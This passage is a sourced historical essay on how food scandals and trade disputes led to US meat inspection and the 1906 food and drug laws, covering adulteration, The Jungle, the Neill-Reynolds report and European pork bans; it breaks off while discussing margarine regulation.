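# How Food Scandals Led to Meat and Food Inspection, and What the Timeline Implies for Government Testing of AI

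## What food inspection is and how it developed, 1850 to 1938

Food inspection is the examination of food, and of the animals and factories it comes from, by public officials with the power to keep bad or falsely described goods away from buyers. King John of England banned the mixing of ground peas and beans into bread in 1202, according to *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, a chronology from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the American colonies had laws on bread and meat. National systems with inspectors and laboratories came much later. Britain passed its first general law against the adulteration of food in 1860. The US government began inspecting meat in 1890, and on 30 June 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act and the Food and Drugs Act, which extended federal control to nearly all the food and medicine that crossed a state line.

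### Why buyers could no longer judge their food

In 1850, villagers could usually judge their food because they had grown it or bought it from someone nearby. In *The Long Struggle for the Law*, the historian James Harvey Young traces much of the demand for inspection to the loss of that ability. Railways carried processed food to a national market, which made giant cities possible, and people in those cities could not see how their food was made.

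Meat is the clearest example of food being produced farther from the people who ate it. Once railways had refrigerated cars, the large packing houses of Chicago and St. Louis could slaughter cattle centrally and send the carcasses east as "dressed beef". *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) reports that by the 1880s dressed beef rivalled locally slaughtered meat in New York and Boston. A local butcher's customers might have heard about a sick steer, but nobody in New York had seen the cattle slaughtered in Chicago. Canning likewise meant that people ate fruit, vegetables and seafood packed far away and months earlier. Ellen Richards, a leader of the home economics movement, wrote in 1885 that her generation lived "in a state of barbarous innocence" about everyday goods compared with its grandmothers.

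Chemistry made it much harder for buyers to judge food by sight and taste, so their distance from producers mattered more. Young's best example is a "strawberry jam" made from apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and the seeds of timothy, a hay grass. James Mann, a congressman from Illinois, brought a bottle of cherries to the House floor on 21 June 1906 and explained that the packer had picked them green to keep them firm, bleached them white with acid, and then dyed them with a poisonous aniline dye. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* reproduces the speech. Simpler frauds were probably more common, such as watering milk or stretching "pure leaf lard" with cotton-seed oil. In Britain, the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, a London parish, explained in 1860 that Parliament had acted because the people who suffered from these frauds could not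 detect them.

This gave honest makers a problem too. If buyers cannot tell good food from bad, they will not pay extra for the good, and a seller who cheapens his product can undercut one who does not. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the slang for a bad used car. In the words of *Sophistication Detected* (1991), a history of adulteration in Britain, "the greater the undetected fraud the greater the return". Brand names partly solved the problem, and firms such as Heinz and Swift worked hard to build them. But brands work by letting buyers avoid a maker whose product was bad, and Law and Libecap point out that buyers often could not recognise a bad product even after eating it. They could not tell by taste, for example, whether a preservative was harmful.

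It is much clearer that these practices were dishonest than that they were dangerous. A 1902 Senate report surveying two decades of studies found that adulteration was reasonably common. Law and Libecap found little evidence of widespread poisoning from dressed beef or canned goods, and the physicians who testified to Congress disagreed about preservatives such as borax. Much of the 1906 food law concerns cheating.

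### What the terms mean

*Adulteration* is making food worse or cheaper by adding, removing or substituting something that the buyer cannot easily detect. The *Pure food act* (1906) of the U.S. Congress, the law usually known as the Food and Drugs Act, gave the word a legal meaning with six branches for food. A food was adulterated if:

- it contained a substance that lowered its quality or strength;
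- another substance wholly or partly replaced it;
- someone had taken out a valuable constituent;
- colouring, coating or powdering hid damage or inferiority;
- it held an added poison or other ingredient that might injure health;
- it was filthy or rotten, or came from a diseased animal or one that had not died by slaughter.

Prosecutors could prove any of the first four without showing that the food would hurt anyone.

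*Misbranding* is selling a product under a false or misleading label. Under the 1906 Act this included selling an imitation under another article's name, claiming a false place of origin, and failing to state how much morphine, opium, cocaine or certain other drugs the package contained. The two offences often occur together, but a sound American cheese labelled as Swiss is misbranded without being adulterated. The journal article *Adulteration of Food and Medicine* (1888) describes a Chicago spice-grinder who sold pepper, cinnamon and cloves as "selected", "pure" and "strictly pure". Only the "strictly pure" grade matched its label, and the "selected" grade could be half filler.

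The Act also let makers sell a mixture containing no harmful added ingredient if the package plainly called it a "compound", "imitation" or "blend", and it did not generally require makers of proprietary foods to reveal their formulas. As a result, a good deal of cheap food stayed on sale under more accurate names.

Meat inspectors examine the live animal before slaughter for symptoms of disease (*ante-mortem inspection*) and the carcass and organs afterwards for damage that the hide concealed (*post-mortem inspection*). Neither inspection finds every problem, however, and trichinae are one example. These parasitic worms in pork, which cause the disease trichinosis when people eat the meat undercooked, are too small to see by eye. From 1891, government staff looked for them under microscopes in pork bound for countries that required this test.

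### Why federal power stopped at the state line

For a long time, state laws and local rules were nearly the only controls on food, and they suited the new national market badly. A state could do little about a factory in another state, and a firm that sold nationally had to satisfy contradictory rules. "We have to manufacture differently for each state," complained one jam maker quoted by Young.

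The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations and among the states, but in this period lawyers generally considered health and safety within a state to be the state's responsibility. Federal food laws therefore had to focus on goods moving between states or countries. The meat law Congress passed on 3 March 1891 covered animals and meat for export or for sale in another state. The 1906 food law banned the shipment of adulterated and misbranded goods across state and national borders, and banned their manufacture only in the Territories and the District of Columbia, which Congress governed directly. Some Southern conservatives thought even this went too far, including a Georgia congressman who objected that the federal government "was not created for the purpose of cutting your toe nails or corns."

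Federal inspection had large gaps. It did not cover a cannery that bought, packed and sold only within Ohio. When goods did cross a state border, the rules for sampling them in the state of arrival covered only unbroken packages, so a grocer who opened a crate put its contents largely out of federal reach. State officials could choose to help by sending specimens to Washington or taking their evidence straight to a federal prosecutor. The restriction to interstate commerce outlived the 1906 Act. The full title of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) still describes it as a law "to prohibit the movement in interstate commerce" of bad goods.

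### Two ways of inspecting

The two laws of 1906 had the same date and constitutional basis but worked very differently. Federal meat inspection had begun before then. *The Bureau of Animal Industry of the United States Department of Agriculture* (Houck, 1924), written by a member of the veterinary bureau that ran meat inspection, calls the first law, of August 1890, a "feeble attempt". Inspectors examined salt pork and bacon for export where it was packed, by which time nobody could tell whether the pig had been ill, and foreign governments refused to recognise the certificates. The 1891 law put inspectors at the slaughterhouse. It required inspection of cattle, sheep and hogs for interstate trade before slaughter, and let the Secretary of Agriculture add an inspection after slaughter where he thought it necessary.

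In 1906 Congress reversed the earlier arrangement, making the post-mortem compulsory and leaving examination of the live animal to the Secretary's discretion. (Daniel P. Carpenter's encyclopedia entry, *Pure Food and Drug Act*, describes examination before slaughter as mandatory, but the Act lets the Secretary order it "at his discretion".) Congress repeated the provisions the next year in *An Act Making appropriations for the Department of Agriculture* (1907), which shows the routine in detail. Plants had to slaughter animals with symptoms separately from the rest. An inspector examined every carcass and marked it "Inspected and passed" or "Inspected and condemned", and the plant had to make condemned meat unusable as food in an inspector's presence. Inspectors reinspected meat brought in from elsewhere before it could enter the processing rooms. They had access to every part of the plant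 day and night, whether or not it was running. They also supervised the sealing and labelling of cans, and the Secretary set the sanitation rules.

The stamp gave the system most of its force. From 1 October 1906, railways and other carriers could not take meat across a state line unless it was marked "Inspected and passed", apart from exempt goods such as meat from animals that farmers had killed on their own farms. If a plant refused to destroy condemned meat, the Secretary of Agriculture could withdraw his inspectors without first winning a court case, and the plant could then no longer get the stamps it needed for interstate trade.

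All other food, and all drugs, were checked by sampling. Officials collected specimens of goods that were on sale or on their way to being sold, and the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry analysed them. If a sample looked adulterated or misbranded, the Secretary notified the party it came from and offered a hearing. If the case still looked sound, he sent the facts and the analysis to the federal district attorney, who had to prosecute. The government could also ask a court to seize the goods, and either side could demand a jury. Unlike later drug law, the 1906 Act rested on the regulation of labels "rather than pre-market approval", according to FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Pre-market approval means that a product may not go on sale until a government body has approved it.

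As a result, a side of beef could not be shipped until an inspector had found it sound, whereas a can of peas could be shipped until the government proved in court that it was unsound. DocsTeach's *Pure Food and Drug Act*, a teaching page from the National Archives, notes that agents had to build both scientific and legal cases to get even "filthy, decomposed, or putrid" food off the market. The penalties for meat were also much heavier. Shipping uninspected meat could bring a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison, while a first conviction for shipping adulterated food brought a fine of at most $200. A dealer with a signed guarantee from a supplier in the United States could not be prosecuted, and the supplier was liable instead.

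Imports were a partial exception, since customs could turn back a shipment without a trial if a sample was bad. The food law also covered imported meat until the tariff of 1913 made it the meat inspectors' responsibility.

General food control usually relied on testing samples, whereas meat inspection had a government inspector examine every carcass. Sampling was the older model, and it came largely from Britain. The UK Parliament's *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875* replaced Britain's earlier statutes. Its central offence, as worded in the Irish Statute Book's *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875*, was to sell, to the buyer's prejudice, food "not of the nature, substance, and quality" demanded. In 1879 an English food analyst won an American trade competition for the best draft law by adapting the 1875 Act. By 1902 the British system had 231 appointed analysts and tested 72,321 samples, one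 for every 450 people, according to *Food Adulteration in 1902* (1903), a journal's digest of the official report.

The American systems became somewhat more alike in 1938, at least for drugs. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, had killed 107 people, many of them children. A law passed in 1938 required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also authorised inspection of food and drug factories, which the 1906 Act had not.

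The American dates below come from Houck, from FDA's *Milestones* and from FDA's *Selected Food, Drug, Cosmetic, Device and Tobacco Laws*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1860 | Britain's first food law lets local authorities appoint analysts. |
| 1862 | President Lincoln appoints a chemist to the new Department of Agriculture, the beginning of the Bureau of Chemistry. |
| 11 August 1875 | Britain's Sale of Food and Drugs Act replaces the earlier laws. |
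| 29 May 1884 | Congress founds the Bureau of Animal Industry, at first to fight livestock disease. |
| 30 August 1890 | Congress provides for inspection of salt pork, bacon and live animals for export. |
| 3 March 1891 | Congress extends inspection to animals slaughtered for interstate trade. |
| 2 March 1895 | Congress gives the Secretary of Agriculture more control over condemned carcasses. |
| 30 June 1906 | The Meat Inspection Act makes post-mortem inspection compulsory and adds control of sanitation, processing and labels. |
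| 30 June 1906 | The Food and Drugs Act bans interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs. |
| 23 August 1912 | The Sherley Amendment, a response to a Supreme Court ruling, bans false curative claims that a seller makes with intent to defraud. |
| 1927 | The Bureau of Chemistry's enforcement work passes to a new agency, which takes the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. |
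| 25 June 1938 | The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires proof of safety before a new drug goes on sale. |

Members of Congress introduced about a hundred food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, when one became the general food and drug law. Scholars have offered three explanations of how federal inspection came about. One is that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, set in Chicago's packing houses, and the muckrakers, journalists who exposed abuses, aroused the public until Congress had to act. Another is that businesses wanted the laws for commercial reasons. Meat packers and livestock producers pressed for the inspection laws of 1890 and 1891 to reopen European markets closed to American pork, and some food makers sought the 1906 food law to hamper their rivals or override differing state laws. The third is that the government's own scientists, especially Harvey Wiley, the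 Agriculture Department's chief chemist from 1883, built up the evidence and alliances for a law that Wiley's own bureau would enforce.

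## The case that public scandal created federal inspection

Of the three explanations, public scandal is the one most Americans learn at school. Congress had passed a meat inspection law in 1891, so the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair* is wrong to credit *The Jungle* with moving Congress "for the first time to regulate food production". A more careful version of the explanation is much harder to dismiss. It holds that reformers had wanted stronger laws for years, but people with money at stake had blocked them or fought each other to a standstill. In 1905 and 1906 the press made voters so angry that opposing a law became riskier for a politician than supporting one. On this account, scandal explains why the laws passed in 1906 rather than in 1896 or 1916, but it need not explain who wanted inspection or what the laws contained.

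### The beef scandal of 1898

An earlier scandal about the same packers is a useful check because it led to no inspection law. Many American soldiers fell ill in Cuba and Puerto Rico during the 1898 war with Spain. Major General Nelson Miles, the army's commander, blamed the meat from Chicago. He told the commission investigating the conduct of the war that the canned beef was defective and that the refrigerated beef was what "you might call embalmed beef", meaning preserved with chemicals.

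Government chemists ran 29 analyses on samples of refrigerated beef that the commission collected from army stores, and found no boric acid, salicylic acid or other harmful preservative. In February 1899, according to American Heritage, the commission issued nine volumes of testimony and findings. It cleared the refrigerated beef of chemical treatment and judged the canned beef "generally of good quality".

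Miles got a second hearing before a military court, and the newspapers followed it closely. On 3 March 1899, the News & Observer's front-page story *Beef Wormy and Putrid* reported that a volunteer engineer had become violently ill after eating the canned roast beef. According to *Finding of the Beef Court of Inquiry Is Made Public*, published that May, the court rejected Miles's charge about chemicals but agreed that canned roast beef was unsuitable on troopships and as a long-term field ration. It censured him for not telling the Secretary of War sooner, held that the packers were not at fault, and recommended no further proceedings. The historian Louise Carroll Wade (1991), in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, presents the ruling as a plain defeat for Miles, omitting the court's agreement with him about the canned roast beef. Wade adds that the two inquiries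 attributed most of the intestinal illness to contaminated water, and some to careless handling and to cans that soldiers had opened days earlier.

No meat law followed. Houck records no legislation on meat inspection between 1895 and June 1906 except the yearly appropriations. This is most likely because the official inquiries mostly cleared the packers, so reformers in Congress had little to legislate against. Another reason may be that the complaint concerned army rations, and the army could fix the problem by buying something else.

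The affair did leave a lasting suspicion. Another article in American Heritage still describes the soldiers' cans as packed with borax and formaldehyde, though the commission's chemists found no harmful substance in the canned meat they tested. The same article dates the start of a pure-food campaign to the soldiers' stories. Sinclair revived the charge in *The Jungle*, claiming that the beef had killed several times as many soldiers as Spanish bullets. In 1906 Miles told a reporter, in *Thousands Are Killed by Poisonous Meats*, that he had known all this seven years earlier and that acting then would have saved thousands of lives. He put the army's deaths from bad meat at 3,000, a figure neither inquiry supports.

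### From serial to book

Sinclair arrived in Chicago in October 1904 with a $500 advance from *Appeal to Reason*, a socialist newspaper, to write about packinghouse workers who had just lost a strike. How much he saw is in dispute. In his autobiography he claimed he passed through the plants "again and again", but Wade found a 1906 interview in which Sinclair counted three visits, one of them an ordinary guided tour. *Appeal to Reason* ran the novel in weekly instalments from February to December 1905, according to Toward Freedom's *Upton Sinclair's "The Jungle"*. The serial seems to have had no effect in Washington.

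Five publishers turned down *The Jungle*. Doubleday, Page and Company accepted it only after sending its own investigator to the stockyards. Toward Freedom reports that the editor of the *Chicago Tribune* had also sent the publisher a 32-page rebuttal, which a publicity agent for the packing firm Armour had written and passed off as a confidential investigation. The book came out on 26 February 1906, according to the encyclopedia article *The Jungle*.

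Doubleday then gave the book publicity that a socialist weekly could not. Its publicity man, Isaac Marcosson, placed extracts in newspapers before publication, advertised widely, and commissioned three articles on the packinghouses for the firm's own magazine. He and Sinclair both sent President Roosevelt advance copies. By June, the Anaheim Gazette's *Horrors of Packing Houses* (1906), a digest of the book in a small-town Californian paper, opened by remarking that no recent novel had "so stirred the country from end to end". Sinclair complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and by accident "hit it in the stomach", because readers cared much more about the meat than about the workers.

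### Two investigations of Chicago

Roosevelt first asked the Agriculture Department to look into Sinclair's charges, although the novel accused the department's own inspectors of taking bribes. History News Network's *Deep Trouble in America's Slaughterhouses* quotes Sinclair's objection that this was "like asking a burglar to determine his own guilt". In early March a departmental committee visited eighteen Chicago plants with federal inspection and three without. It reported on 5 April, and again on 13 April after Roosevelt told its members to answer the critics point by point.

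The committee found good, fair and bad conditions, often in the same plant and sometimes in the same room. In one plant, the hog-killing area had a clean brick floor but dirty windows and unpainted walls. The plants without federal inspection were generally unsanitary throughout. The committee thought Sinclair had picked the worst room in any establishment and ignored the good ones, and it called his story of poisoned rats going into the meat hoppers a "deliberate misrepresentation of fact".

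Accounts differ on why Roosevelt was dissatisfied. Wade writes that he found the reports too detailed and wanted a clear answer. Roosevelt told Congress that the committee's early findings had revealed "such wholly unexpected conditions" that he wanted men from outside the bureau to look as well. Both explanations could be true. He chose Charles Neill, the federal Commissioner of Labor, and James Bronson Reynolds, who had worked in a New York settlement house, a charity centre in a poor district. According to the archive's summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles Patrick Neill* (1906), he asked Neill on 16 April to weigh the department's report against his own investigation.

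The two men spent two and a half weeks in Chicago and signed a short report on 2 June, which Congress printed as *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (1906). The report deserves to be taken seriously mainly because they stated as fact only what they had checked themselves. People on many sides offered them affidavits and documents, and they rejected most as unverifiable.

They saw workers shovel meat from filthy wooden floors, where other workers had been spitting, and put it into chopping machines. A man preparing the best grade of export sausage, which would be eaten uncooked, knelt on the table among the meat in dirty trousers, in a room with no water. A freshly washed hog slid off its rail and partway into a men's privy, and two employees picked it up and hung it with the other carcasses without cleaning it. In another plant, several hundred pounds of cooked scraps lay on a table, mixed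 with pigskin and bits of rope, and the man in charge said they would go into "potted ham".

The most important finding for the law was that cans of meat carried labels saying their contents had passed inspection under the Act of 1891. Federal inspectors had examined only the animal at slaughter and knew nothing of what happened to the meat afterwards. In two plants, Neill and Reynolds watched workers wash old labels off cans, heat the cans to "liven up" the contents, and prepare to put on fresh labels with the government's name. One superintendent admitted that his stock was more than two years old. The packers were using a government guarantee that no official could honestly have given, a problem that went beyond a few dirty rooms. Neill and Reynolds recommended inspection at every stage of processing, dated labels, power to make sanitary rules, and a ban on sending uninspected meat across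 state lines.

### The Beveridge amendment and the House

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced a meat inspection bill on 22 May without waiting for the report, according to History News Network. The Senate passed it as an amendment to the Agriculture Department's funding bill on 25 May, the date given in the title of the House Committee on Agriculture's *Hearings before the Committee on Agriculture* (1906). This was clever because the department's financial year began on 1 July, so the House could not easily let the funding bill die.

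The amendment went next to the House Committee on Agriculture, chaired by James Wadsworth of New York. Roosevelt's dealings with him are the best evidence for the scandal explanation. On 26 May, according to the archive's summary of his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth* (1906), the president offered to withhold the damning findings, for fear of their economic effects, if he got his law. Five days later he wrote again that he considered Wadsworth's proposed changes ruinous and now felt he had to publish the findings. This threat makes sense only if both men expected publicity to move votes.

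Sinclair was meanwhile giving *The New York Times* his own version of the investigators' findings, including plants "overrun with rats" and lard made from hogs that had died of cholera. Roosevelt sent the report itself to Congress on 4 June. In his covering message, which The American Presidency Project reproduces as *Special Message* (1906), he called the conditions "revolting" and asked for inspection "from the hoof to the can". He also threatened to take the government's inspection labels off canned goods if Congress did nothing, which would have hurt the packers badly.

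The packers denied the president's charges. On 5 June, the Houston Post (1906) printed those charges beside the packers' statement that their plants were clean, their products wholesome and their methods sanitary. But the packers also had practical reasons to settle. HeinOnline's *The Jungle and Food Safety* repeats a claim that American sales of meat products halved within a year of the book's publication. I would want a better source for that figure, since the same overview wrongly states that the Neill-Reynolds report stayed sealed for years, but even a smaller fall would help explain what happened next.

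The packers' allies in the House mostly argued about the terms of inspection, not against inspection itself. Wadsworth's committee questioned Neill and Reynolds closely, then produced its own text, the *Substitute for Amendment 29* (1906), dated 13 June. Roosevelt wrote to Wadsworth the next day that "almost every change is one for the worse". Wadsworth gave the correspondence to the press on 15 June, with a reply that called the president "very, very wrong", as The Leavenworth Times (1906) reported. In a further letter, Roosevelt admitted that he had overlooked the substitute's provision for inspectors to enter plants at any hour, but he kept his other objections, above all to a clause on the courts.

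Roosevelt then gave way on the wording. On 16 June, in the *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Albert J. Beveridge* (1906), he wrote that he slightly preferred the Senate's text but did not think the difference vital, and that he cared about results. Knowt's *The Jungle and the Debate over Federal Meat Inspection in 1906*, a set of student notes and so a weak source, dates the compromise to 18 June and credits it to the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon. The reformers lost the dates on cans and the fee on each slaughtered animal. Roosevelt had wanted the fee to pay for inspection, but the Treasury paid instead.

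Roosevelt signed the law on 30 June 1906. That was 124 days after Doubleday published the book, 39 days after Beveridge introduced his bill, and 26 days after the Neill-Reynolds report reached Congress. The meat inspection law had not changed in the previous eleven years.

He argued for the fee because he thought public anger, though powerful, would not last. If inspection depended on a yearly vote of money, he told Congress, it would be easy and natural to vote too little whenever there was "no particular public interest in the subject." Without a law, he expected the improvements in Chicago to last only as long as people remembered the investigation. He wanted to make inspection permanent while people were still angry.

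### Patent medicines and the food and drugs bill

The Food and Drugs Act followed a separate scandal over patent medicines, the secret-formula remedies that makers advertised as cures for almost anything. From October 1905 to February 1906, *Collier's Weekly* ran "The Great American Fraud", a series on them by the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams. EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* describes the series as especially influential among many such articles. Before the series ran, the House had passed a general food and drugs bill, but Senator Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island and his conservative allies had kept it in committee.

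The Senate passed the food and drugs bill on 21 February 1906, five days before *The Jungle* appeared as a book, so the novel can hardly have produced that vote, though Adams's articles could have. The articles also fit the Act's drug clauses better than anything in Sinclair, since a buyer who had just learned that a soothing syrup might contain opium would want the label to list it. *The Jungle*'s role came later, when the bill still had to pass the House.

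Law and Libecap consider the two scandals together. They argue that food and drug bills had failed since the 1890s because the groups supporting regulation wanted incompatible things. In 1905 and 1906, they say, Sinclair and the magazines "electrified" opinion enough for a winning coalition to form. They also point out that lurid stories sold magazines, and that readers could not easily check claims about unfamiliar products.

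Some of the pressure on Congress was clearly broad. One petition for the pure-food bill in the Congressional Record (1906) came from a women's clubs' delegation representing 42,000 women. Other pressure looks organised. On 19 June a senator from Wyoming read out a telegram from a stock raiser asking for rigid inspection "at Government expense", and a colleague said he had just received ten or twelve "almost in the same language" (Congressional Record, 19 June 1906). The stock raisers had a commercial motive, but the scandal had created it by threatening demand for their cattle.

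### Whether the scandal was true

The Bureau of Animal Industry never accepted Sinclair's account. Its 1924 history calls *The Jungle* "extremely sensational and misleading as to the essential facts". Later critics agree, and Wade quotes Roosevelt writing to the journalist William Allen White that "three-fourths of the things [Sinclair] said were absolute falsehoods". Neill and Reynolds told the House committee that their criticisms applied only to the canning and preserving of meat, and that they had tried and failed to verify some of Sinclair's statements. Harvey Wiley's chemists had studied packinghouse products from 1900 and found preservatives in only 6 per cent of samples, which Wiley then considered safe.

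Some of this counts strongly against the novel. Neither official investigation confirmed the rats, and the packinghouse workers' union journal called the book "greatly overdrawn". But much of what disgusted readers was the dirt, and Neill and Reynolds's account of it is close to Sinclair's. Testing a can for borax, as Wiley's chemists did, would not reveal that the meat had been on the floor. Wade's claim that Roosevelt's message to Congress ignored everything favourable in the report also isn't quite fair, since Roosevelt said the evil seemed "much less" in dressed carcasses than in canned goods.

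The bureau was also defending its own record. Houck ran one of its divisions, and its chief introduced the book as a "tribute" to the bureau's workers, past and present. Sinclair had accused those workers of passing diseased animals for money. Neill and Reynolds sided with the bureau on that charge. They judged inspection after slaughter to be careful and conscientious, and faulted the law for not extending inspection further. The bureau therefore had good reason to resent the novel, but this did not show that the plants were clean.

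Even an exaggerated scandal can lead to a law. Houck, who strongly disliked the book, wrote that it "stirred the public" and that the agitation it caused culminated in the 1906 Act. The magazine *Outlook* argued at the time that even if the suspicions about meat were unfounded, only federal legislation could calm them. *In Roosevelt's Name We Bust Trusts* (Junod, 2005) reprints a line from the humour magazine *Puck* of 13 June 1906: "only by exaggeration and uproar can we get abuses abated".

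The embalmed beef affair of 1899 is a harder problem for this explanation. It had a famous accuser, sick soldiers and front-page testimony, yet it changed no inspection law. The obvious differences in 1906 were that the president's own investigators backed the central complaint, a senator had a bill ready, and households that bought canned meat felt threatened. Two cases are too few to show which of these was decisive. It seems that disgust alone was not enough, and that someone in office had to confirm the story and have a use for it.

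### What the explanation predicts

If scandal created federal inspection, the government should have had little or no capacity to inspect before 1906, because without public demand there would have been no money for it. Capacity here means inspectors, the legal power to act on what they find, and tests that can detect what they cannot see. All three should have grown quickly after the scandal, at least while public anger lasted.

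The new powers over sanitation and processing fit this account, as does the growth of the inspection force, which roughly tripled within two years. But federal inspection already existed before that expansion, with about 760 people inspecting more than forty million animals a year. Neill and Reynolds spent part of their time in Chicago watching government veterinarians work on the killing floors under a law passed fifteen years earlier.

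## The case that trade and industry created federal inspection

The government veterinarians whom Neill and Reynolds watched in 1906 had their jobs because of a dispute over exports. No scandal comparable to *The Jungle* had preceded the law of 1891. Houck, who worked for the bureau that employed the veterinarians, conceded that the arguments for the first inspection laws were "based wholly on economic considerations". According to the economic explanation, businesses wanted federal inspection because a government stamp would help sell their goods or because the rules would hurt a rival, and talk of public health mostly served to win over everyone else.

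Proponents of this view disagree about which businesses pushed for inspection. The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), credited the largest Chicago packers, who in his view wanted inspection to improve their export trade and welcomed the burden it put on small competitors. The economist Gary Libecap, in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1992), points instead to the local butchers and cattle raisers those packers were displacing or underpaying. Patrick Newman, an economist and fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, argues in *Playing the Defense* (2024) that the packers mostly reacted to bills others had proposed and rewrote them to suit themselves.

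### The European bans on American pork

American meat exports grew from $21 million in 1870 to $134 million in 1881. During those years European governments began to ban American pork on the ground that it carried trichinae. Italy and Austria-Hungary banned it in 1879, Germany and Spain in 1880, France, Turkey and Romania in 1881, Greece in 1883 and Denmark in 1888. Britain kept buying American cattle, but from 1879 it required importers to slaughter them on the docks where they landed, because some American herds had a contagious lung disease. By 1882 meat exports had fallen to $69 million.

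The longest quarrel was with Germany. In *Dangerous Meat?*, a history of the dispute, Uwe Spiekermann (2010) dates the first German decree to 23 June 1880. It covered all American pork except ham and bacon, which the government added in 1883.

Newman sees the bans as disguised protectionism, with politicians choosing health rules because tariffs would have raised food prices too visibly. Spiekermann, whom he cites, thinks the German decree was mainly about health. Many Germans ate raw ham and sausage, and doctors had recorded about 8,500 cases of trichinosis and 513 deaths before 1880. Americans cooked their pork, and fewer than five a year died of the disease. Other evidence supports Newman. German inspectors found trichinae in about 4 per cent of American pork, but a similar share of German hogs was infected. Most of the southern German states accepted the ban on American pork although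 they had no comparable system for examining their own. Both motives probably played a part. Houck thought the foreign governments were within their rights, but suspected that the most sensational reports came from people who wanted American competition gone.

The packers at first hesitated to ask for inspection because asking looked like an admission that their meat was unsafe. But in 1884 one of their lobbyists proposed a voluntary inspection system for exports, which the packers would pay for. Congress founded the Bureau of Animal Industry that year, over the objections of the packer Nelson Morris and the Chicago Live Stock Exchange, but gave it no power to certify meat. Germany wanted a reliable microscopic examination of export pork, so the new bureau did nothing to lift the ban. By 1889 exports had fallen to $59 million.

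### The laws of 1890 and 1891

The Senate took up export inspection in early 1890. According to Newman, the Senate bill would have placed inspectors at the port of shipment and required pork to have spent sixty days in salt. Armour and Company sent William Campbell, a former Illinois state senator, to lobby for inspection to be moved to the packers' own plants and limited to pork for countries that demanded it. He succeeded, and the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the law of 30 August 1890 was "entirely satisfactory" to the packers.

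The inspection did not satisfy the governments it was meant to persuade. They refused certificates for meat that inspectors had seen only after salting and that nobody had examined for trichinae. The packers' lobbying did not cause this defect, since an inspector at the docks would have seen the same salted pork.

Jeremiah Rusk, the Secretary of Agriculture, asked Congress for a stronger law, which it enacted on 3 March 1891, six months after the first. The new act moved inspection to the slaughterhouse and barred ships from leaving with cattle or beef for export unless an official certificate covered the cargo. Rusk's regulations added the microscopic examination of pork that Germany had demanded. Philip Armour told the *Tribune* that the law "seems to meet the case fairly well".

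Inspection began at a New York plant on 12 May and in Chicago in June, with representatives of foreign governments watching. Germany lifted its ban on 3 September 1891, and Denmark, Italy, France and Austria soon did the same. In 1892 the United States exported 38 million pounds of inspected pork. It had failed for more than a decade to reopen these markets, but succeeded within six months of passing a law that the importing countries would accept.

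Besides inspection, Spiekermann notes, Washington's pressure on imports of German sugar helped persuade Germany to give way. Germany soon restricted American meat again. From 1892 German local authorities could re-inspect some American pork and charge importers for it. In 1894 Germany banned American cattle and fresh beef, and a German law of 1900 led to inspection procedures so burdensome that after 1903 they closed the market to American meat.

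The pork examination itself is good evidence for the export explanation. American buyers got no such protection, although some American doctors asked for it.

### Butchers, cattle raisers and dressed beef

Exports do not explain why the 1891 law also covered animals slaughtered for sale in other American states. Libecap argues that it did so because the refrigerated railway car had turned local slaughterhouses and cattle raisers against the Chicago packers. Shipping a dressed carcass was much cheaper than shipping a live steer, so local slaughterhouses in the east were losing trade. Cattle raisers in the west believed that the handful of large buyers they sold to were holding down the price.

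The butchers' national association denounced "diseased, tainted, or otherwise unwholesome meat" from Chicago. In 1889 butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that officials inspect cattle alive within the state before anyone could sell the beef there. Beef from cattle slaughtered in Chicago could not meet that rule, even if the cattle had been healthy. Armour fought the laws in court. The butchers' trade paper complained of lung disease in Chicago cattle but ignored the same disease in the eastern states.

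These groups could all support federal inspection because they expected different things from it. Marc Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, explains that the butchers hoped inspectors would confirm that dressed beef was unwholesome, while the cattle raisers hoped inspectors would refute the rumours, which hurt cattle prices. The packers wanted the inspection stamp to reassure foreign buyers and nervous Americans. Libecap thinks the meat law and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies, both drew on resentment of the packers.

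The packers gained the most from the bargain. The state inspection bills would have kept their beef out of eastern markets, whereas the federal stamp helped sell it. Newman reports that inspected goods sold for an eighth to a quarter of a cent more, and that by the mid-1890s federal inspectors covered 76 per cent of the beef and 52 per cent of the pork intended for interstate and foreign trade. But the packers had to bear the loss when inspectors condemned sick animals.

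Libecap also argues that the disease claims were largely false. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* quotes his conclusion that there was "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption". He reasons that firms that had invested so much in plant had no incentive to ruin their reputations by selling bad meat. This part of the argument is weak. By Newman's own account, the packers secretly sold condemned meat at home after 1891, and Congress passed the law of 1895 to stop them. Marc Law cites later research by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who found that the major packers often sold diseased meat despite those investments. The butchers had selfish reasons for talking about sick cattle, but *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (2004), an earlier article by Olmstead and Rhode, described tuberculosis in cattle as a serious and growing threat to human health by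 1900.

### Margarine, baking powder and whiskey

The same thing happened in other trades whenever a cheaper product appeared. Margarine, invented in France in 1869, reached the United States in the early 1870s and sold well to working-class households because it cost much less than butter. Dairy farmers called it "the greasy counterfeit". Several states required producers to colour it differently from butter or banned it from boarding houses and prisons. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged its makers $600 a year, its wholesalers $480 and its retailers $48, according to Law and Libecap.

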